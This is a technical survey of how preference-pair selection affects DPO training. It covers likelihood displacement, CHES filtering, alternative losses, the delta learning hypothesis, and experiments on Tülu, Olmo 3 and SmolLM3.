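The most serious result came from trying to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither of the responses were refusals, a reward model chose the better one.

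DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Both models already refused most of the requests, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. The label on such a pair doesn't indicate whether to refuse, but training on it lowered the probability of the rejected refusal and, because the two were similar, of the preferred one too. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

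Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. On the full dataset, adding a supervised loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response also prevented DPO from lowering refusal rates, but filtering the data raised them more. DPO on SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from a varied set of models and had human labels, caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusal rates.

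Filtering worked similarly when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest CHES scores, so keeping only those pairs might have worked as well, without calculating CHES. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. They do not claim that displacement is usually harmful, and they leave open whether CHES filtering would help with instruction following.

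### Explanations that do not depend on similarity

Later work has confirmed that chosen responses often become less probable, but has also found causes in the loss itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a typical case in which Pythia-410M was trained on Anthropic-HH. The log-probability fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and by 26.35 for rejected ones, but rose by 5.85 for the model's most likely output.

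*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains such gains by a "squeezing effect". When training makes one token less likely, the freed probability goes mostly to whichever token is already the most likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable, as it usually is late in training. Lowering its probability further teaches the model little about the preference but keeps moving probability to the model's most likely output, which makes the chosen response less likely too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* therefore keeps the pairs but weakens the training signal from rejected responses once they become very improbable.

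Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. They prove that the DPO loss also fits a weaker objective, which penalises drift only on the responses in the dataset. The best policy under that objective gives each of those responses at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability. The proof assumes that some response outside the dataset would earn at least as much reward, which is very likely when the dataset has only two responses per prompt. The proof doesn't require those two responses to be similar. It shows that the loss permits such large drops in probability, but not that training must cause them.

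Pipano and colleagues proposed an alternative loss, SquaredPO, whose penalty does not reward lowering the probability of the chosen response. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and measured, at several points in training, how far the probability of each chosen response had moved from its original value. It moved less with SquaredPO than with DPO. SquaredPO's benchmark results were competitive with DPO's but not clearly better, so reducing this displacement did not by itself produce a much better model.

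A model can still learn to write better answers when good responses become less probable, possibly because this displacement can be concentrated in a few tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined how each token's log-probability changed after DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes were smaller than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so one such token can make the whole response far less probable even if the others hardly change.

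Im and colleagues add a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses moves away from its original value:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)+\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and for long responses the method adjusts the probabilities for length. In the "No" and "Never" example, the penalty is 0 when the chosen response's probability rises and about 1.3λ when it falls, so the two trained policies no longer have the same loss. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method improved AlpacaEval 2.0 scores by more than 20% in relative terms and general benchmark scores by more than 9%.

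Similarity still seems to matter, including outside DPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers can lose probability or barely gain any under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled responses to each prompt. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes two nearly identical attempts by a search agent. One ended with the correct answer, "North Queensland Cowboys", and the other with "North Queensland". GRPO gives each attempt a single reward, so the penalty for the wrong answer also fell on steps it shared with the correct attempt.

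### Training on close pairs with a different loss

If the loss is at fault, deleting close pairs may throw away useful information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deleting close pairs from UltraFeedback in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. They counted a pair as close if the reference policy's log-probabilities for the two responses differed by no more than 3. Deleting these pairs barely changed DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which went from 32.6% to 32.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 24.1% to 23.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

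The models were then trained further on 100 of the deleted pairs using a method called ComPO. It tries well over a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer and checks which ones make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. A change that lowers both probabilities does not count as a success. ComPO then combines the results into a single update. Win rates rose to 35.8% and 26.2%, but the Mistral model's score on Arena-Hard fell from 14.4% with ordinary DPO to 10.5%.

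In a variant with more random changes, Chen and colleagues applied ComPO to a Mistral model that had already trained on every pair with DPO. It reached 27.0%, about the same as the 27.1% reached when they deleted the close pairs first. These results don't prove that the close pairs caused the gain, because ComPO also gave the models an extra stage of training.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler alternative called MixDPO. It sorts pairs by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings and trains with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, starting with the largest. Once the gap falls below 0.5, it switches to a supervised loss, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs fell below that threshold.

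The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback.

| Training method | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| DPO, 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| DPO plus a supervised loss, all pairs | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| MixDPO, supervised loss for gaps below 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
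| MixDPO, supervised loss for gaps below 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| MixDPO, supervised loss for gaps below 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

CHES filtering made the model worse here, and removing more pairs made it worse still. This is evidence on the question that Razin and colleagues left open. The filter prevented serious harm in a dataset full of paired refusals, but it removed useful pairs from a general one. Filtering was also slow, since calculating the scores took 50 minutes on hardware that could train on the whole dataset in 40.

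MixDPO's best result is well above DPO's, and part of the gain seems to come from the change of loss. After the same first stage of training, Pang and colleagues tried training on the close pairs with DPO, discarding them, and training on them with the supervised loss. The supervised loss gave the highest length-controlled win rate. MixDPO also improved on DPO with Mistral-7B, from 5.1% to 7.7%, and with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 19.5% to 29.5%.

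However, MixDPO's gains depend heavily on its settings. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 put its length-controlled win rate below that of ordinary DPO, and raising it to 1.5 removed almost all of its gain over the starting model. When the researchers applied the supervised loss to the second-closest tenth of the pairs instead of the closest tenth, the win rate was 8.7%, also below DPO. MixDPO also trailed DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B, scoring 16.6% to DPO's 20.4%. Pang and colleagues credit the supervised stage with discouraging overlong answers, but the large gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates suggests that the answers were still long. These benchmarks measure the quality of answers, not the probability of chosen responses, so they cannot show that MixDPO works by preventing displacement.

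### Choosing pairs as the model changes

A pair that harms a model at one stage of training may help it at another. Wu, Cai and colleagues studied this in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), using math problems where the chosen response has the correct final answer and the rejected one does not. They started with 3,000 existing pairs and removed repeated problems and pairs whose two responses had the same final answer. This left 1,659 pairs, and they added 2,475 new ones.

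If two responses have the same final answer, that answer cannot be used to label one correct and the other wrong, so there is good reason to remove such pairs even if they cause no displacement. But the experiments do not show how much removing them helped, because all the methods that Wu and colleagues compared used the cleaned dataset.

They score the remaining pairs by "gradient utility":

$$\text{utility} = \frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon}$$

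Here p is the probability of the recorded preference under the policy's implied rewards, and ε is a small constant. The numerator measures how strongly the pair pushes on the margin. The denominator measures curvature, which is how quickly that push changes with the margin. Wu and colleagues use curvature as a sign of unstable updates. If ε is negligible, the utility is 9 when p is 0.1, 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

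The score therefore favours pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong, while the 50% rule from active learning favours pairs on which it is uncertain. Favouring confident mistakes is risky when labels are unreliable, because the policy may be right and the label wrong. In Deng and colleagues' tests, pairs whose estimated margins contradicted their labels gave the worst results. The score is safer to use in mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

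The correlation between the rankings of pairs early and late in training was below 0.5, so a selection made before training soon goes out of date. Wu and colleagues' method, SAGE, divides the data into successive pools, scores each pool with the current policy and trains only on the highest-scoring pairs. It uses a version of the score that adds the two responses' separate utilities and adjusts for length. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SAGE averaged 59.0% over eight mathematical benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for training on all pairs and 54.0% for a random subset of the same size. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 37.3% over five runs, compared with 36.1% for training on all pairs.

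This suggests that selection can improve the final model as well as save computation, but it is only weak evidence about displacement, because Wu and colleagues used noise-contrastive alignment instead of DPO. That loss trains on each response's own implied reward, not just the difference between the two, so it does not leave the chosen response's probability unconstrained as DPO does.

### Deletion, other losses and reward models

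Deleting a pair has the strongest support when its label gives no information about the behaviour the developer wants to teach, as when both responses are refusals in a dataset meant to teach refusal. In a general dataset, a pair of similar responses may still contain one worth imitating, and the results of Chen, Pang and their colleagues suggest trying a different loss before discarding the pair.

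Changing the loss doesn't guarantee a better model either. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added a supervised term to a length-normalised form of DPO. The implied reward of chosen responses stayed within 0.08 of zero, while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. The term can therefore hold the reward of chosen responses steady, but in Pang and colleagues' test a similar term more than halved DPO's win rate. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after correction for multiple tests. A developer can check for harmful displacement by tracking the probability of chosen responses and reading what the model writes instead.

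There is less reason to delete similar pairs when training a separate reward model. Its scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, so lowering the scores of both responses does not automatically raise the score of a third. If the two responses have almost the same internal representation, the label has little effect on the model, so it is mostly wasted rather than harmful. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also finds that a separate reward model learns through these representations alone, while the reward implied by a DPO policy also depends on the exact tokens. Training with DPO can therefore lower the implied reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one but uses different words.

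Using a separate reward model does not remove the risk entirely, because the policy still has to learn from that model's scores. If the developer trains the policy with GRPO, correct responses can become less likely when the policy samples similar incorrect ones. Deleting similar pairs from the reward model's training data would not prevent this, because the policy generates those responses later.

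## Whether a pair needs a good response or only a clear difference

A clear difference between two responses makes a label more reliable, but both responses may still be bad. Some researchers hold that DPO cannot make a model much better than its chosen responses, so developers should pay for good ones. Others hold that the chosen responses set no such limit, because a model can learn from two responses worse than its own, provided that one is better than the other.

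### The argument for a ceiling

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out which policy minimises the DPO loss. Let π_w(y) be the probability that response y appears as the chosen response and π_l(y) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two are drawn independently for each prompt, the best-fitting policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

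This holds even if the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the right-hand side reduces to π_w, so the trained model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that we can't reasonably expect a model to be much better than the responses it was taught to prefer. They also argue that the rejected responses matter less, because the result hardly changes when rarely chosen responses are rejected more or less often.

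However, the ceiling applies only in that special case. In the next example, answers are poor, fair or good, and the chosen responses are worse on average than the reference policy's.

| Answer | Reference policy | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Trained policy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Fair | 50% | 40% | 30% | 48% |
| Good | 30% | 20% | 10% | 43% |

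Only 20% of the chosen responses are good, but training raises the policy's share of good answers from 30% to 43%. The formula depends on the ratio of good answers among chosen responses to good answers among rejected ones, which is two to one here. With a β of 0.1, which is closer to normal practice, the share of good answers would reach 97% if training ran to the minimum. The formula therefore supports the second view at least as well as the first.

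Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. This can hold only for a model that treats every response separately. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on "No" and "Never" made "Yes" more probable, although "Yes" was neither the preferred nor the rejected response.

### Varying one side at a time

The experiments support the first view more strongly. Pan and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. A reward model sorted five responses per prompt into tiers from best to worst. The researchers then trained the model on pairs in which they held one side fixed and varied the other, using 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0,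 in per cent, averaged over three runs. Before preference training, the model scored 12.7%.

| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. But a better chosen response also widened the gap between the two responses, so the lower half of the table doesn't separate the effect of quality from the effect of the gap. Which pairs worked better also depended on the benchmark. Training on pairs of best and high responses gave better results on AlpacaEval than training on pairs of high and worst ones, but with UltraFeedback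 it gave worse results on the other four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions.

In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They built six datasets from UltraFeedback, including two pairs of datasets with the same chosen responses but different rejected ones.

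| Average reward of chosen response | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Win rates rose consistently with the quality of the chosen responses. When the gap was similar, each extra point of reward in the chosen response added 2.3 to 4.0 points to the win rate, whereas each extra point of gap added less than 1 when the chosen responses were fixed. Better chosen responses also raised scores for general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics, while the gap barely affected those scores.

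This is good evidence that better chosen responses help, but does not establish a ceiling. Even the dataset with the worst chosen responses raised the win rate from 12.7% to 21.3%. The experiment also used a single trained model and did not measure whether the weaker chosen responses were worse than that model's own.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, reached a similar result with the same starting model. They collected responses from 17 models, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score them from 0 to 9, and trained on 30,000 pairs at a time. With the distribution of score gaps held constant, training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher, averaged over six benchmarks, than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. The difference on Arena-Hard was 17.1 points.

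Gaps of 2 or 3 worked best in their test, with an average 1.29 points higher than for gaps of 1 and 5.42 points higher than for gaps of 4 or more. The result for wide gaps agrees with *Finding the Sweet Spot*, where the lowest-scoring response was a poor choice for the rejected side. He and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated their main tests with other prompts and another judge.

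### Discarding pairs the model has outgrown

If the quality of the chosen responses limits what a model can learn, a developer should drop a pair once the model can write something better than the chosen response. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) had already turned this idea into a training method. Before each pass over the data, the model being trained writes one response to every prompt. A reward model trained on the same dataset scores both this response and the chosen one, and the method discards the pair if the new response scores higher.

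One test of the filter used a mixture in which half the pairs were random. In the other half, the chosen response was the best of sixteen and the rejected one was drawn at random from the rest. With filtering, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did about as well on this mixture as with plain DPO on best-of-sixteen pairs alone. In a second test, a quarter of the responses came from the Anthropic-HH datasets and the rest from the model itself. Filtering raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against its starting point from 54.3% to 62.8% for helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% for harmlessness.

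The two halves differ in more than the quality of the chosen response. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of sixteen lies about 1.2 standard deviations above the better of two, but the expected gap within the pair also grows, from about 1.1 to 1.9 standard deviations. Morimura and colleagues explain the benefit by arguing that DPO makes poor chosen responses more probable and good ones less probable. However, DPO often makes chosen responses less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement, which complicates this explanation.

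The problem may be specific to DPO. When Morimura and colleagues trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the mixture worked about as well as the better data. A reward model only has to learn which response is better, which fits Scheid and colleagues' point that comparing two bad responses does no harm.

### When DPO turns into imitation

Pan and colleagues identify one setting in which almost only the chosen responses matter. The chosen responses are fixed in advance, while the rejected ones are fresh random samples from the policy as it trains. With a small β, DPO gives every pair a weight of about one half. Lowering the probability of random samples from the policy then has no effect on average, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. DPO therefore reduces to ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses, plus a small penalty for leaving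 the reference policy.

Their measurements support this. On UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 37.6%, and supervised training on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%. On the other benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than a point. In this setting, the quality of the chosen responses does limit the model, because a model that only imitates cannot learn what would be better than its examples.

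He and colleagues tried a method that looks similar, pairing high-scoring responses from other models with low-scoring ones from the model they were training. The resulting model scored 15.9% on Arena-Hard, barely above its 13.8% before this training, while training on a balanced mixture of sources gave 34.7%. The reverse arrangement, with the model's own responses always chosen, gave 27.6%.

The two results are compatible because the failed test used rejected responses that the researchers had collected once and picked for their low scores. These responses were neither fresh nor random, so their effects did not cancel out. The source of a response also predicted its label perfectly. A model can fit such data by learning to avoid its own style, whatever the quality of the answer.

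### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a clear difference can be enough. They hypothesize that preference training on some pairs can make a model better than the chosen response, even when that response is no better than what the model already writes. Supervised training on the same response should be useless or harmful.

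Their simplest experiment uses the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. After supervised training on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels cut the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

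DPO learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the number of headings in either example. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result is also a warning, because the pairs showed that more headings were better but not how many were enough.

Geng and colleagues then tested real differences in quality. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained two Llama models on the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model initially averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. Supervised training on the chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, the same model was trained to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter model. This raised its average to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gains are small, but supervised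 training on the same chosen responses made the model worse in both tests.

### A cheap recipe against strong supervision

The largest test replaced the preference data behind Tülu 3, a leading open model at the time. The original data contained strong models' responses to 271,000 prompts, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about 10,000 dollars. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller model of the same family. The larger model's response always counted as better, so no judge was needed. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

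| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

Training on pairs from Qwen's 3B and 1.5B models worked as well as training on the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 and the original ones at 4.44. With each of the three pairs of small models, the trained model also scored well above the model whose responses it had learned to prefer, which is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling set by the quality of the chosen responses. The recipe also matched the original data on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, scoring 55.0 compared with 54.8 for the original data.

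Some of the improvement on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, may be ordinary learning from a stronger model. The starting model scored 31.2, while the two models that supplied chosen responses, Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 3B, scored 41.6 and 63.1. With Qwen 1.5B as the source, the MATH score rose by 8.7 points, while the other ten benchmarks rose by an average of only about 1.4. Still, some gains fit the hypothesis. Qwen 1.5B scored 66.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet training on its responses raised the starting model's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

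*Decomposing the Delta* extends the test to models that reason at length. Training on pairs from two weak models, with s1-7B's response chosen over s1-3B's, improved an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model about as much as training on pairs with checked answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Supervised training on the s1-7B responses made the model worse. However, mathematics scores still rose slightly when the chosen response had an incorrect answer and the rejected response a correct one, which does not fit the hypothesis well. Either the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer, or part of the benefit comes from running DPO on almost any pairs. Reversing the labels lowered scores in Geng and colleagues' experiments, which counts against the second explanation.

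### Why a difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that sorts points into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. A student classifier learns to prefer a better teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosine similarities of the student's, better teacher's and weaker teacher's weights to the correct weights. Accuracy rises with this similarity, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing.

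On average, each training step moves the student's weights in the direction of the better teacher's weights minus the weaker teacher's. That difference points partly towards the correct weights whenever α_c is greater than α_r, even if both teachers are worse than the student. Training helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle \;>\; 0$$

Here e₀ is the part of the student's weights that is perpendicular to the correct weights, and e_Δ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers' weights. The first term is the useful signal, and the second is harmful when the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing mistakes. With many features, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the second term is usually small. With an 80% accurate student and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate,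 2,000 features are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help the student.

The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it can be small. If the three classifiers' errors are unrelated, training the student in this example to the best point raises its accuracy only from 80% to about 80.2%. Training for far too long would lower it to about 57%, below both teachers, because the student's weights would end up pointing along the difference between the teachers' weights. The gain is larger when the teachers make the same mistakes, since shared mistakes cancel when one teacher's weights are subtracted from the other's. This may be one reason to take both responses from the same family of models.

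The result also depends on the teachers' differences being mostly unrelated to the student's errors. If two language models differ consistently in, for example, length or formatting, every pair pushes the student in the same irrelevant direction.

### Use in Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

*Olmo 3* adopted the idea for its reasoning models. Further supervised training on responses from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, so the paper paired those responses with much weaker ones from Qwen3 0.6B. It filtered the chosen responses for unwanted topics and for claims to be another company's model, but left the rejected ones unfiltered because the model might learn from their faults.

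For the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO on these pairs raised 14 of 17 benchmark scores. Its score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest and from 75.8 to 81.9 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Its scores fell on two instruction-following benchmarks, from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval and from 37.0 to 34.4 on IFBench.

Olmo 3 supports only half of the hypothesis. It shows that training on a contrast can help after imitating the same chosen responses no longer does. But those responses were not weak. They came from Qwen3 32B, which outscored the pre-DPO model on 15 of the 17 benchmarks. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without lengthy reasoning, the developers combined pairs of this kind with pairs scored by a judge, and found that the two kinds worked better together than either did alone.

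SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter open model that Hugging Face presents in *SmolLM3* with its full training recipe. Olmo 3's developers cite it as an example of pairing models of different ability, and slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice* describe SmolLM3's developers as having converged on a similar way of making preference data. Their use of the method is therefore better evidence that it is practical than that the hypothesis persuaded them.

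### Differences that do not help

Geng and colleagues looked for the limits of their hypothesis by making 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired responses widened, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models helped less than expected from their quality gap, probably because the chosen responses were much worse than the starting model's own.

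Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model, the strongest of the seven, and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was suppressing responses that were far better than anything the model could write. If so, a good chosen response can't make up for a rejected response that is nearly as good.

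*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairing responses from a 7-billion-parameter search agent with those of its 3-billion-parameter counterpart also failed to improve a stronger model. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of the pairs had exactly one correct answer. In those pairs, the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. GPT-4o agreed with size-based labels on 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs, so preferring the larger model's answer seems to work better for some tasks than for others.

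Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a dataset built from many models' responses and a judge's labels, and replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.80 points, while training on the replacements lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across several pairs of models. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on the replacements than on the original data.

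They trace the failure to habits of style. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who looked only for bold text, and guessed when it didn't separate the responses, would pick the chosen one 80% of the time:

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(0.9-0.3)=0.8$$

More data does not reduce this figure, because every pair has the same bias. In their data, responses from Qwen3 4B were longer than those from Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs. For another pair of models, a simple classifier perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses to mathematics problems using only formatting features. The experiment with headings shows how DPO can use such a cue.

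Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores, without a judge. Three of the four models trained this way improved more than they had with single pairs, but they still fell well short of the results from the original data.

These results are evidence against using one pair of models for a whole dataset, but they provide little evidence about weak chosen responses, because most of the chosen responses came from models that were larger or newer than the ones being trained. The results are also hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which used a single pair of models and data made in much the same way. The two experiments trained models of different sizes and used different models to write the responses, but neither difference obviously explains such opposite results.

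### Where the two views really conflict

The studies agree on more than their titles suggest. Pan and colleagues accept that a model learns nothing from DPO when the two responses are alike, and Geng and colleagues accept that a model gains less when the chosen responses are much worse than its own. Both groups find that widening the gap between responses stops helping much beyond some point.

The papers disagree about whether improving the chosen responses still helps once they are as good as the model's own. Geng et al. find that further improvement adds little, while Pan et al. and He et al. find that it keeps helping. All three groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement, but they differed in other ways.

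| | Pan and colleagues | He and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Pool of several models | 17 models, including the one being trained | Two models of one family |
| How chosen quality varied | Reward model's score for each response | Judge's score for each response | Size of the model that wrote them |
| Main measure | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average of six benchmarks | Average of eleven benchmarks |
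| Effect of better chosen responses | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Levels off near the model's own quality |

The second row may matter most. Selecting the best response to each prompt favours answers that suit that prompt, but it can also favour features that judges tend to score highly. Taking all the responses from a larger model raises their average quality without selecting individual responses. A higher score on AlpacaEval, where a language model is the judge, could therefore partly reflect preferences that judges share. Geng and colleagues used benchmarks that depend more on factual knowledge, mathematics and code, where style counts for less. They also reported only the best dataset for each source of chosen responses, which leaves out the cases where strong chosen responses did harm.

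The filter of Morimura and colleagues discards a pair when the policy's own response beats the chosen one, but according to the delta learning hypothesis, those pairs are still useful. The filter would probably remove most of the data from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B, which raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT by 2.1 points. That gain doesn't show whether the remaining pairs would have done better, because a useful pair can still be worse than another that takes the same labeling effort.

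### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would vary the quality of the chosen response independently of the gap in quality between it and the rejected one, and repeat this with models that write worse than the responses and models that write better. Pan and colleagues' six datasets vary the two independently for one model. A fuller test could use three levels of chosen quality (below, equal to and above what the trained model writes) and three sizes of gap at each level. It would keep the prompts and the number of pairs the same, and use each source model's responses equally often as chosen and rejected, so that style could not predict the label.

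If the quality of the chosen responses limits what a model can learn, a model trained on chosen responses worse than its own should gain nothing, however wide the gap between chosen and rejected responses. If a clear difference is enough, the model should improve as the gap widens. With the gap fixed, raising the quality of the chosen responses above the model's level should keep helping under the first view but soon stop helping under the second. Supervised training on the same chosen responses would show how much of any gain came from imitation, and training with reversed labels would show how much came from DPO on any pairs at all. The evaluation should include tasks with checkable answers, since a judge that shares the preferences of the model scoring the responses would bias the results towards the first view.

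## The case for pairs that differ in one relevant respect

Even when one response in a pair is clearly better, the label shows only which one won, not why, so a model could learn to favor anything that sets the winner apart. *From Weights to Words* (2026) calls such labels "informationally sparse". Some researchers therefore want the two responses to differ in something that matters and in as little else as possible.

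### One label, several explanations

Suppose annotators compare two explanations of inflation. One is accurate, long and bulleted, and the other is inaccurate, short and plain. They pick the accurate one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2 in the Bradley-Terry model. If reward is a weighted sum of accuracy, length and bullet points, each counted as 0 or 1, we can infer from the labels only that the three weights add up to 2.

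The table shows three sets of weights that fit these labels equally well. The last column gives the margin by which each set would favour a short, plain, accurate explanation over a long, bulleted, inaccurate one.

| What the model rewards | Accuracy | Length | Bullet points | Margin, first pair | Margin, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Length only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
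| All three equally | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | −0.67 |

Gradient descent from weights of zero leads to the weights in the last row, because every step changes all three by the same amount. The trained model gives the accurate response only a 34% chance of winning the second comparison, and more labels on pairs like the first won't change that.

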